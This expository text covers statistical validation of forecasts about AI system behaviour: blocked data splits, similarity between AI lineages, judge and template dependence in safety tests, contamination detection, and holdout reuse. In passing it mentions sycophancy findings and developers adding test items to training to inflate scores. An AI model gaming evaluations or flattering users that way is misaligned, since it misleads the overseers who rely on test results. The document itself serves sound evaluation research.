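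Such resemblance makes a model's errors depend on each other, so its confidence intervals are too narrow. It also allows an irrelevant input to stand in for a relevant one. Climate, for example, changes gradually across the islands, as the lizard population does. Because climate roughly indicates location, a model with climate as an input can fit the lizard data well even if climate has no effect on lizards. Modellers often check the errors for leftover patterns, but here they would find few, because the climate input already accounts for them. A random split does not expose the mistake either, since most held-out islands have neighbours in the fitting data. Similarly, if the large AI systems in the data all come from one careful developer, a behaviour model might attribute their low rates of deception to their size.

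The remedy is a blocked split, which holds out whole groups of related observations. Roberts and colleagues suggest a procedure along these lines:

1. Measure how far the resemblance extends in the raw data, for example the distance beyond which two sites are no more alike than any other pair.
2. Decide whether the model will have to predict for new places, times, groups or species, for conditions outside the observed range, or for both.
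3. Divide the data into blocks that match this purpose and are at least as large as the resemblance extends. A model meant for new herds needs whole herds as blocks.
4. Hold out the blocks in turn, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the blocks left out.
5. Refit the model to all the data for the final predictions, and report the error from step 4.

One of their examples uses satellite tracking of 43 female elk in Alberta to model which parts of the landscape the elk use. When they split the recorded positions at random, every elk contributed to both the fitting and the test, and the model seemed outstanding. When they held out whole elk, its performance fell notably and varied much more between held-out sets. Preventing overlap between the home ranges of held-out and fitted elk caused no further drop, so the individual elk was a large enough block. An analyst of AI behaviour can make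 the same comparison between holding out AI systems and holding out developers. If a behaviour model does no worse on held-out developers than on held-out systems, sharing a developer probably adds little dependence between systems.

Random splits can also lead a modeller to choose the wrong equation. Roberts and colleagues simulated 50 species whose body mass depended on latitude and ancestry, then tried several ways of choosing among eight equations of increasing complexity. Random splits led to the correct equation in at most 18% of the simulations and tended to result in equations that were too complicated. A regression that accounted for ancestry led to the correct one in 60%, and blocked splits also did well. The regression still underestimated the error, while most of the blocked splits gave estimates closer to the true error.

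Blocking can also make a model look worse than it is. Cold places tend to lie near other cold places, so a modeller who holds out the north of a map may hold out every cold site. The model must then extrapolate to temperatures absent from the fitting data, which overstates the error for a user who only wants to fill gaps within the known range. Roberts and colleagues advise making blocks no larger than necessary and scattering them, for instance in a chessboard pattern, so that each held-out set covers most conditions. If the model is meant to predict under new conditions, such as a warmer climate, the split should require the same kind of extrapolation.

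Unwanted extrapolation is hard to avoid with AI systems because so few developers make them. If one developer made all the largest systems in the data, holding out that developer means predicting the behaviour of systems that are both from a new developer and larger than any in the calibration data. A poor score then does not show which difference caused the failure. Scattering the blocks cannot help in this case, because only one block contains the largest systems.

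### The dispute over forest maps

Ecologists disagree about whether blocked splits give the right answer, and their main dispute concerns maps of forest biomass, the mass of living trees per hectare. Two widely used maps of tropical forests had good validation scores but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, blamed random splits. They built a map in the usual way, with a machine-learning model that predicted biomass from 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables. Forest inventories covering 11.8 million trees in five countries supplied measured biomass for about 60,000 squares, each a kilometre wide. The model's accuracy depended heavily on the split:

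| Method | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Random split into ten parts | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Spatial split into 44 clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the average everywhere | not applicable | 82 |

The model's squared error is about half that of the simple average under the random split and about nine-tenths under the spatial one. Ploton and colleagues also tested the model on single squares after removing all fitting data within a set radius. R² was 0.50 with no exclusion zone, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 kilometres and practically zero beyond 100. It fell because squares up to about 120 kilometres apart have similar biomass in the inventories.

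A second model, given only each square's map coordinates, did about as well at every distance. Ploton and colleagues could locate a square to within about 25 kilometres using the 36 variables alone, so the variables were in effect a substitute for coordinates. The model that used them could therefore predict a square's biomass from its neighbours, even if biomass had no useful relationship to the satellite images.

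Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that spatial splits measure the wrong quantity. They define a map's accuracy by its error over all the squares on the map, including the many that may lie close to a measured one. They prefer probability sampling, which means choosing the test squares at random, with every square having a known chance of selection greater than zero. In the simplest version, the test set includes squares near to and far from the fitting data in about the same proportions as the whole map. The resulting accuracy estimate is unbiased however closely neighbouring squares resemble each other.

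Wadoux and colleagues tested this by treating an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so that they knew the real error of every model they fitted. Random splits gave nearly unbiased estimates of that error when the squares used for fitting lay evenly or at random across the area, but underestimated it when the squares were clustered. Spatial splits overestimated the error, and the version with exclusion zones overestimated it greatly in every case. They conclude that nobody should use spatial splits to assess a map.

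They are right about what map accuracy means, but their criticism restores less confidence in the African result than it might seem to. The inventories there form dense clusters with large gaps between them, and in their own experiment random splits were too optimistic for data arranged this way. The accuracy of the whole African map is therefore probably between the two R² values. Their criticism also doesn't affect the comparison with the coordinates, since the two models did about equally well under every exclusion distance, including none.

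Probability sampling has limited use for AI forecasts. A developer could randomly sample last month's user requests to estimate how often its current system misbehaves on them. But nobody can sample AI systems that do not yet exist, so forecasts about the next generation have to rely on splitting past data in a way that imitates the gap between past and future systems.

In *kNNDM*, Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues use this principle to design splits for maps. They too regard probability sampling as the best method where it is possible. Where it is not, they measure the distance from every place on the map to the nearest fitting site, and look for a split in which the distances between test sites and fitting sites have the same distribution. If the fitting sites are not clustered, a random split is enough. Otherwise their algorithm groups the sites into clusters, tries many numbers of clusters,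 and keeps the split whose distances match best.

They tried it on simulated data for the Iberian peninsula, with 100 fitting sites in arrangements from very regular to strongly clustered. Matched splits gave fairly reliable error estimates in every arrangement, while random splits failed on clustered sites and spatial splits usually overstated the error. The better the distances matched, the closer the estimate was to the true error. Matching distances is the most useful idea to come out of the dispute, because it replaces a general preference for random or blocked splits with something the modeller can measure. It accounts only for distance, though, and a nearby place can still differ if conditions there have changed.

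Some papers report the error under both kinds of split. *Mapping the density of giant trees in the Amazon* gives a typical error of 4.8 trees per square kilometre under ordinary cross-validation and 10.5 under spatial cross-validation. Readers can then use the figure that better suits their purpose.

### Klemeš's four tests

The best-known scheme for testing a model under changed conditions comes from hydrology rather than ecology. Hydrologists often have to predict the flow of a river that nobody has measured, or of a familiar river after the climate or land use has changed. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed that models meant for harder tasks should face harder tests. His four levels of test are below, with invented counterparts for AI. A basin is the area of land that drains into a river.

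| Test | Example from hydrology | Counterpart for a behaviour model |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | Fit to one period, test on another in the same basin | The same AI systems on new tasks of the same kind |
| Proxy-basin | Fit to one basin, test on a neighbouring one | An AI system from another developer on the same kind of task |
| Differential split-sample | Fit to wet years, test on dry years in the same basin | The same AI systems, fitted on short chats and tested on long tasks with tools |
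| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Fit to wet years in one basin, test on dry years in another | Another developer's AI system on long tasks with tools |

*Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* applies the scheme to three basins in Zimbabwe and reduces it to two questions, whether the river has flow measurements and whether the climate is stable. An analyst of AI behaviour can similarly ask whether someone has already tested the AI systems in the forecast, and whether those systems will operate under the same conditions as in the tests.

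Klemeš said that the scheme contained no new ideas, and that passing all its tests was necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues review later work on the differential test in *Technical Note* and add two limitations. The test can be too easy, because past wet and dry years may differ from each other far less than the future climate differs from the present one. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the cause may be the calibration method rather than the model's equations.

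They also offer a quicker check for models that take a long time to recalibrate. The hydrologist runs the model once over at least 20 years, calculates its bias for each year, and looks for a correlation between that bias and temperature, rainfall or humidity. On 21 French basins, the trends were similar to those from repeated recalibration. An analyst could plot a behaviour model's errors against release date or task length in the same way. A clear slope would be a warning against using the behaviour model for later systems or longer tasks, though with only a few systems, the lack of a slope would prove little.

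### What withholding data costs

Holding out data leaves less for fitting the model. Arsenault, Brissette and Martel (2018), in *The hazards of split-sample validation in hydrological model calibration*, measured the effect of this loss on three North American rivers, using one model with six parameters and another with 21. They had 25 years of data for each river. They used the first year to start the model and eight randomly chosen years for a final test, which left 16 for calibration and validation. They calibrated the models on between one and all 16 of these years and repeated this with 30 different sets of test years, running nearly 240,000 calibrations in total.

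Arsenault and colleagues call validation "futile at best, detrimental at worst, and deceiving in all cases". The more years they used for calibration, the better the models generally did on the final test, and using all 16 years was the best strategy. Validation scores depended heavily on which years were in the validation set, so a hydrologist who relied on them could easily reject good parameter values.

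That goes too far, because their own evidence comes from held-out data. They could compare the strategies only because they had kept eight years out of the calibration. The gain from adding the last year or so was also small, and they admit that an improvement of 0.001 in their accuracy score, where 1 is perfect, might not matter in practice. On a river with 35 years available for calibration, adding the last few brought no clear gain. Most importantly, they chose rivers whose flow showed no trend, so the test years were like the calibration years, and modellers need validation much less when they know that the future will resemble the past.

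Their compromise is more persuasive. They would validate the model first and, if it passes, recalibrate it on all the data. Roberts and colleagues recommend the same final step and expect the refitted model to do slightly better than its validation score. This suits behaviour models, because an analyst with only ten AI systems needs the three held out for validation in the final forecast too. But as with the refitted time-horizon forecasts, only later releases can test the new version. If developers have changed how they train their systems since then, it may do worse than the earlier version did in validation.

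### How alike related AI systems are

AI systems have something like ancestry. Developers often build a new system from an older one, reuse training data, or train a small system on the output of a larger one, its "teacher". Systems connected in any of these ways belong to one lineage. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, applied a method from population genetics to reconstruct these relationships. They give two systems the same fragments of text to continue, many times over, and compare how often each continuation appears. For systems 1 and 2, with P(a|g) as the share of continuations of fragment g that begin with the characters a, the similarity and distance are:

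S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

D = −log S

The sums run over all fragments and continuations. Suppose one fragment has two possible continuations. One system chooses them 80% and 20% of the time, and the other 60% and 40%. Then S is 0.56/0.595, or 0.94, and D is 0.06. Two systems that never give the same continuation have a similarity of 0 and an infinite distance. Yax and colleagues found 128 fragments with 32 continuations each to be a good compromise between precision and cost. The resulting trees of 111 open and 45 closed systems largely matched the known families.

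They then used the distances to predict benchmark scores. Because scores within a family can be highly correlated, they held out one whole family at a time. Roberts and colleagues knew of no earlier use of such splits for biological species, so this is a fairly direct transfer of the ecological method to AI.

A distance of this kind would also let analysts match a split to its purpose, as Linnenbrink and colleagues do for maps. An analyst predicting the next release from a developer already in the data can usually learn from its predecessor. Holding out all of the developer's systems makes the test too hard because it removes that predecessor, while holding out systems at random makes it too easy because a smaller version released on the same day may remain in the fitting data. It is better to hold out a release with its siblings and everything that came later, and keep its predecessors.

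How much lineage matters depends on what the analyst measures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two AI systems choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 349 systems on one leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. A shared developer added about 7 percentage points, and a shared basic architecture added about 8. Across 71 systems on a second leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices, and a shared developer added only 2 points.

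Unrelated systems are therefore much more alike than expected by chance, and holding out a lineage removes only part of the dependence. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate systems make more similar mistakes, even when their developers and architectures differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key would affect unrelated systems in the same way, but the systems would still not be independent for the purposes of a test. Official family trees may also be incomplete. Kim and colleagues found two systems, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

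*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These correlations overstate the resemblance between the systems, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who guessed independently, but always close to 50%, would have almost perfectly correlated errors on this measure.

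Wrong answers to exam questions also differ from the conduct that safety tests measure. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 AI systems from seven developers play 38 games from game theory. In coordination games, the systems differed little and the developer had no systematic effect. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A system's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

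But knowing the developer did not reliably predict how the next release would behave. Anthropic's four leading systems all cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. Google's Flash systems went from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8% over three generations, while OpenAI's rate fell from 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. A forecast that each release would behave like the one before would have been off by 28 points for the third Flash system and 32 for GPT-5 Mini. Size complicates the OpenAI trend, as the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A behaviour model that passed a test on a random split of these 25 systems could still fail badly on the next release.

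*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) found a weaker effect of the developer across 18 traits, including several kinds of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On the 14 traits with a clearly undesirable end, developers ranked fairly consistently, with Anthropic's systems usually best and Meta's usually worst. But systems from the same developer differed from each other about as much as the developers' averages did. One small Meta system accounted for much of Meta's poor result, and a larger one did better than every Anthropic system at avoiding false balance between strong and weak arguments. Bosnjakovic points out that each developer's hundreds of answers came from only three or four systems, so the significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

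According to GYROval, a comparison of AI systems should treat each system as one cluster, and the usual methods need about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 systems, a test designed to have a 5% false-positive rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. If the developer is the right unit, Affonso's large study has only seven clusters. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) describes using one system from each series as a simple precaution, so that related systems do not inflate agreement. Repeating the analysis with one system from each of eight developers gave similar results.

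Prediction across families can succeed when the analyst has some results from the new system. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports on methods that estimate an AI system's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. For families left out of the fitting, the best method's ranking of the systems still correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking. Forecasting is much harder before anyone has tested the new system.

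### Splits for safety tests

Safety tests have further sources of dependence besides the AI systems. A person or another AI system, the scenario generator, writes the situations. A judge, usually also an AI system, decides whether each response counts as harmful or deceptive. An analyst can hold out any of these:

| Basis of the split | What the analyst holds out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
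| Scenario template | All scenarios built on certain templates, with their paraphrases and repeated runs | Does the forecast work for new situations, or only for new wordings of old ones? |
| Scenario generator | All scenarios from one writer or AI system | Does the forecast depend on the habits of one generator? |
| Judge | All grades from one judge | Does the forecast predict what the AI system does, or how one judge grades it? |
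| Lineage | All AI systems that share a base system, training data or teacher, whoever released them | Does the forecast work for AI systems unrelated to those in the fitting? |
| Release period | All AI systems released after a certain date | Would the forecast have worked for later systems if someone had made it on that date? |
| Developer | All AI systems from one developer | Does the forecast work for a company with its own training methods? |

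Templates are the easiest to handle if the analyst records which template each scenario came from. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every response separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

The choice of judge can change the result a lot. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) describes an experiment with one judge and 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge graded as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and across the six systems tested, most of the variation came from rewording alone. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that replacing the scoring method changes the measured rate of unsafe responses more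 than replacing the set of prompts does.

Estimates of the judge's overall importance differ. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variance in ratings on one safety benchmark to the judges. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the AI system under test matters more than either the judge or the scenario generator. These results are compatible because the first analysis treats each pair of prompt and response as one item, so it does not separate the differences between AI systems. An analyst who uses the same judge to fit and test a behaviour model may be predicting that judge's standards.

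Using a new judge from another developer helps only partly. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing judges from different families makes their errors less correlated, but that the judges still miss some of the same errors. The analyst therefore needs people to grade at least some of the held-out responses.

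Lineage can also affect the test through the choice of questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, used AI systems from five families to help select its items, then checked how each family did on items chosen without help from its own member. Meta's systems scored 0.12 higher on these items, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and those of DeepSeek and xAI scored 0.07 higher. The differences for OpenAI and Google were negligible. A system that had no part in selecting the questions can thus lose points because a related system did, and holding out the first system does not remove the effect.

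*Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) shows that a strict split by lineage is practical. The study predicts how AI systems will respond to further training. During development, its program fits the predictor to two families and tests it on a third. Before opening the results file, the program saves the predictions with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. In a further test on IBM's Granite family, all predictions were also fixed before the training that would produce the results.

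The analyst should choose the split that resembles the intended use. The invented record concerns the next release from each of three developers, on new office tasks, so the closest match is a split by both release period and template. The analyst would hold out each developer's latest release and score predictions for it only on templates not used in fitting. Holding out a whole developer would test a harder claim than the one in the record. Holding out the latest releases leaves seven of the ten earlier systems for fitting and three for the test. Three systems are too few for a precise score, however many tasks each performs. If a developer has started training on cases that resemble the test, even a good score may be weak evidence about ordinary use.

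## Checking whether the held-out data were used in the fitting

Even a well-chosen split fails if the held-out data have already influenced the fitting, a problem researchers call leakage. An analyst may have seen the results before settling on a behaviour model, or a developer may have trained the AI system on the test tasks. Most published methods for detecting leakage address the second case, because AI systems train on far more text than anyone can read. An auditor can start with direct evidence of access to the held-out data and turn to statistical signs when that evidence is insufficient.

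### Dated records

The check starts with a record of who could see the held-out tasks and results, and from what date, together with dated versions of the behaviour model. If the analyst fixed the final version on 1 March and nobody ran the tests until 10 March, the results cannot have influenced it. For the AI system, the relevant dates are when the test's authors first shared the tasks and when the developer finished training, including any later fine-tuning.

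Such records show that leakage was possible, but someone with access to a file may never have opened it. They also miss routes that nobody logged. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways for test items to get into training data. Developers may collect the test's own files from the web, collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the problems, fine-tune on question sets that resemble the test, or deliberately add test items to raise a score. An access log might reveal deliberate additions, but it is unlikely to mention a blog post.

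### Marker strings and text overlap

Some test makers put a marker string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file of a test. Developers can then search their training data for the string and delete the files that contain it. An auditor can give an AI system the beginning of the string and ask for the rest. If each character is one of 16 digits, the chance of guessing the last eight is one in 4.3 billion, so a correct answer is very strong evidence that the system trained on the string. It is weaker evidence that the system trained on the test, because people also quote marker strings on web pages that contain none of the tasks. A wrong answer does little to show that the system didn't train on the test, since someone may have copied the tasks without the string, or the string may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the system to memorise it.

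An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the test tasks, for example by looking for any 13 consecutive words that also occur in the test. This finds exact copies, but it also produces false alarms when the test and the training data quote the same law or news story. It misses translations and paraphrases, such as a scenario about a missing file that reappears as one about a lost parcel. This gap is serious because altered copies can help an AI system nearly as much as exact ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which masked or otherwise altered test items raised scores almost as much as clean data of the same kind.

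Outside auditors rarely have the training data, so they have to look for signs of memory in the AI system's output. Many methods use the probabilities that the system assigns to each word, on the theory that familiar text is less surprising to it. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that these signals can be weak in modern systems and that small changes in wording can alter the verdict. Commercial developers also tend to hide the probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, describe a method that needs only the output:

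1. The auditor gives the system the beginning of a document and records the next token (a word or part of a word) that it produces.
2. The auditor repeats this with extracts from three similar documents placed in front.
3. The auditor notes whether the extracts turned a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse.

The extracts usually improve predictions of unfamiliar text because they indicate the kind of document. They tend to worsen predictions of memorised text, which the system already predicts well. The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In one patent document from a system's training data, 11 of the 13 changed predictions got worse, a score of 0.85. In a patent from 2025, which the system could not have seen, only one of 11 did, a score of 0.09. Only about a tenth of predictions change, so the method concentrates on 16 promising positions in each document.

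Lau and colleagues tried this on 11 open systems with known training data. On average, a dataset from the training data scored higher than an unseen one in 95% of comparisons, compared with 73% for a test of whether the system could continue a document word for word. The unseen datasets were all more recent, so changes in subject or style could explain part of the difference. Lau and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a change of subject does not easily explain why relevant extracts made predictions worse.

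The method worked much less well on commercial systems. Two Claude systems usually replied as an assistant would instead of continuing the document, which made the audit unreliable. For Kimi and DeepSeek systems, datasets they had very probably trained on scored about the same as texts from 2026. A highly capable system predicts familiar text so well that the extracts change few of its predictions, which leaves little to measure. A low score for a leading system is therefore poor evidence that it did not train on a test. Lau and colleagues accept that such evidence cannot prove that a developer used particular data.

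### Comparing the old test with a fresh one

An auditor can also check whether leakage affected the score by writing a new test to the same specification as the old one and giving both to the same AI system. A much higher score on the old test suggests that the system had already learned some of that test's answers.

In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems to compare with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. They matched the new problems to the old ones for difficulty, using measures such as how often people solved them. Some AI systems scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading ones showed little or no drop. Systems that were more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops, which supports leakage as part of the explanation.

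A gap can also arise because the new data are harder, as an earlier case shows. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition systems. They followed the original procedure closely, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, and those with the best scores on the old photographs generally lost the least. If their lead had come from years of tuning to the old test, they should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to the way Recht's team had picked photographs whose labels a small number of people agreed on. Some of that agreement was luck, so the photographs were on average less clear than they seemed. This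 explanation left less than 4 points of the drop unexplained.

AI systems that predate the old test can help separate leakage from difficulty, since they cannot have trained on it. If they lose 5 points on the new test and a recent system loses 12, greater difficulty could account for 5 of those 12 points, and only the other 7 need another explanation. This correction is rough because older systems are usually weaker, and on ImageNet weaker systems lost more when the photographs became harder.

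The new test also has to be more than a rewording of the old one. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a code that determined which was correct. Nothing in the task showed how the code determined the answer, so an AI system without that information could only guess. Singh then trained two add-on modules for each system and type of task, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and repeated every training example 32 times. Every task therefore had one score from a module trained on its answer and one from a module that was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not affect the comparison.

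| Version of the task | Average gain from having seen the answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.3 |
| Paraphrased | 6.3 |
| Same logic, with a changed database layout or programming interface | 4.1 |

An auditor who compared the original tasks with the paraphrases would have found almost no gap and missed nearly all of the effect. Comparing the originals with the more heavily altered tasks would have shown a gap of about 2 points, only a third of the effect.

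The gains on the original tasks ranged from 3.2 to 10.7 points across two AI systems and two types of task. They depend on choices such as the number of repetitions and how strongly each module affected the output, and the tasks were impossible to solve by ability alone. Subtracting 6 points from a score on another test would therefore not be a sound correction for leaked items. Singh also cites an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues in which the effect depended on how many copies of a test the training data contained, another reason to expect no standard correction.

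### Counting how often the team consulted the held-out set

Held-out data can influence a method even if the team never trains on them. This happens when the team tries a method, looks at its score, keeps the parts that seemed to work and tries again. The final method then depends on which items were in the test. The hydrologists whom Oreskes and colleagues criticised had the same problem when they readjusted their models after each poor match. Keeping the test set private does not prevent this, because the team still learns from the scores. The auditor therefore needs to know how many methods the team scored on the held-out set, including those it abandoned.

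Picking the highest score is enough to cause a bias. Suppose a team, or a group of AI agents acting as automated alignment researchers, compares 150 equally good methods. Each has a true pass rate of 80%, and the team scores each on 200 independent items. The standard error of a score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the mean. The best score should therefore exceed the true rate by about 2.65 × 2.83 = 7.5 points. (The normal distribution is an approximation here, and an exact calculation gives about 7.1.) The team would report a pass rate of about 87% for a method that is no better than the other 149. The bias depends on both the number of methods and the number of items:

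| Equally good methods compared | Expected excess with 200 items | Expected excess with 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 150 | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |

These figures assume that the methods' errors are independent. Variants of one method tend to pass and fail the same items, so picking the best of them inflates the score less. If their scores correlate at 0.75, the excess is half as large. Many attempts also don't prove that the winning score is badly inflated, since the winner may be the better method. The simplest way to find out is to score the winner once on fresh items.

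The count is easy to get wrong. It leaves out conversations in which a colleague mentions which scenarios are failing, and a glance at one overall score counts the same as an afternoon spent reading the answers.

When each result guides the next attempt, the bias is harder to calculate, because the held-out data affect which methods are tried. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the bias can be with a simulation on pure noise. The simulation had 10,000 cases for fitting and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had random values for 10,000 variables and a label decided by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no rule could predict the labels of new cases more than half the time. The simulated analyst picked variables that correlated with the label in the fitting data, then kept those that correlated in the same direction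 in the held-out data. A rule combining 500 of these variables was right in over 63% of the held-out cases.

This happens because, by chance, about 32% of the variables pass the first filter and 16% of those also pass the second, which leaves about 500. Their average correlation with the held-out labels is only about 0.015, so each is almost useless alone. But all 500 are slightly correlated in the right direction on those particular cases, so the rule that combines them gets about 63% of those cases right, compared with half of new cases.

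Dwork and colleagues give a simple bound based on the count. If everything the team has learned from the held-out set amounts to k yes-or-no answers, the chance that a bad method passes the next check by luck is at most 2ᵏ times its chance on an untouched set. If that chance was one in 100,000, ten earlier answers could raise it to about one in 98. After 17 answers the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. A full score gives the team more information than a yes-or-no answer, so the bound passes 1 after fewer scores.

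### The reusable holdout

To make a held-out set last longer, Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm that stands between the analyst and the data:

1. The analyst asks a question, such as how often a certain rule is right.
2. The algorithm works out the answer on both the fitting data and the held-out data.
3. If the two are close, it returns the answer from the fitting data. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
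4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. The threshold is also slightly random.
5. When the budget runs out, it answers no more questions.

The noise keeps any single held-out case from having much effect on the answers, so the analyst cannot learn the peculiarities of the set. Questions that reveal no overfitting do not count toward the limit, so the analyst can ask a very large number of them. In the simulation, the algorithm prevented the overfitting with a threshold of 4 points. In a second simulation, where 20 variables really were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good rule.

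The formal guarantee, however, requires very large samples. By the formula, answering 150 questions with errors below 10 points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget requires about 1.4 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants in their proof for direct use, and looser settings worked with 10,000 cases in the simulation, but a safety test may have only a few hundred tasks. The proof also requires the held-out cases to be independent draws from the population of interest, which rules out forecasts about next year's AI systems and tasks built from shared templates. Finally, every question has to go through the algorithm, and a developer who reads the answers from failed tests has bypassed it.

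The rebuilt ImageNet suggests that reusing a test often does less harm than it could in theory. Researchers had used the old test for years, and its ranking of systems still held up on new photographs. But the old test had 50,000 photographs. If 150 systems all had a true accuracy of 80%, the highest score among them on a test that large would be less than half a percentage point above 80%. The ImageNet result is therefore little reassurance about a test with 200 items.

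### When the same data can serve twice

These checks all test whether the held-out data were used earlier, but philosophers disagree about how much earlier use matters. John Worrall argues that data used to set a theory's free parameters cannot also support the theory itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, he holds that such data support one version of a theory over others only if the general theory has independent support. In the hare and lynx example, the pelt counts that Carpenter used to choose α = 0.55 would support that value over 0.90 if the Lotka-Volterra equations are right, but would not support the equations themselves.

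Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, reject this as a general rule. Many climate scientists insist on separate data for calibration and confirmation, but Steele and Werndl show that Bayesian reasoning does not require it. A Bayesian treats a model as a collection of versions, one for each setting of its parameters, and judges it by how probable the versions make the data on average:

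P(data | model) = Σ P(data | version) × P(version | model)

Suppose two behaviour models each have four versions that seemed equally plausible beforehand. The first model's versions give the observed results probabilities of 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, an average of 0.04. The second model's versions give them 0.08, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.02. The results therefore favour the first model by two to one, even though the second has the best-fitting single version, because the second model's other versions give the results zero probability. The same results also show which version of each model fits best, so they can be used for both fitting and testing.

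Steele and Werndl's main example is Harvey and Kaufmann's comparison of two groups of climate models, one with only human influences on the climate and one with natural influences as well. Nobody knew how strongly aerosols, small particles that mostly cool the climate, affected temperature, so Harvey and Kaufmann estimated this from past temperatures. The best-fitting versions all included natural influences. The same temperature record therefore narrowed the range for the aerosol effect and favoured the models with natural influences.

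This argument holds only if the analyst judges how plausible the models were without the data. Steele and Werndl give the example of a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring at the crime scene. The earring has already raised the detective's suspicion, so it can't count as further evidence against the visitor. Similarly, if test results make one behaviour model three times as credible as another, an analyst who counts the results twice will conclude that it is nine times as credible. This mistake is easy to make when the results suggested the model in the first place.

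Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give the most useful explanation of why successful predictions seem to count for more than a good fit to known data. They suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting. Parameters fitted to noise do not help predict new data, so a correct prediction is evidence that the modeller did not overfit.

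Cross-validation is one such guard, and it uses every observation for both fitting and testing. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, compare a model that uses two inputs with one that uses only the first. The larger model must fit six data points at least as well, because it includes the smaller model as a special case. But when they leave out each point in turn and predict it from the other five, the larger model's average error is 19.0 and the smaller one's is 13.8. They choose the smaller model and refit it to all six points. The method works only if future data come from the same source as the six points.

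Steele and Werndl are right that earlier use does not automatically disqualify data, and for some behaviour models it hardly matters. If an analyst fixes the equation in advance and fits two parameters to 300 independent tasks, the error on new tasks of the same kind is only about 1.3% higher than the error on the fitted ones, according to the regression formulas for fitted and fresh data. An analyst who tried 150 equations and remembers only the last needs fresh data, because they have no comparable way to work out the correction. The Bayesian calculation does not help either, because it requires the plausibility of each equation before the results came in.

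## Why held-out data stop being independent when the developer trains the AI system

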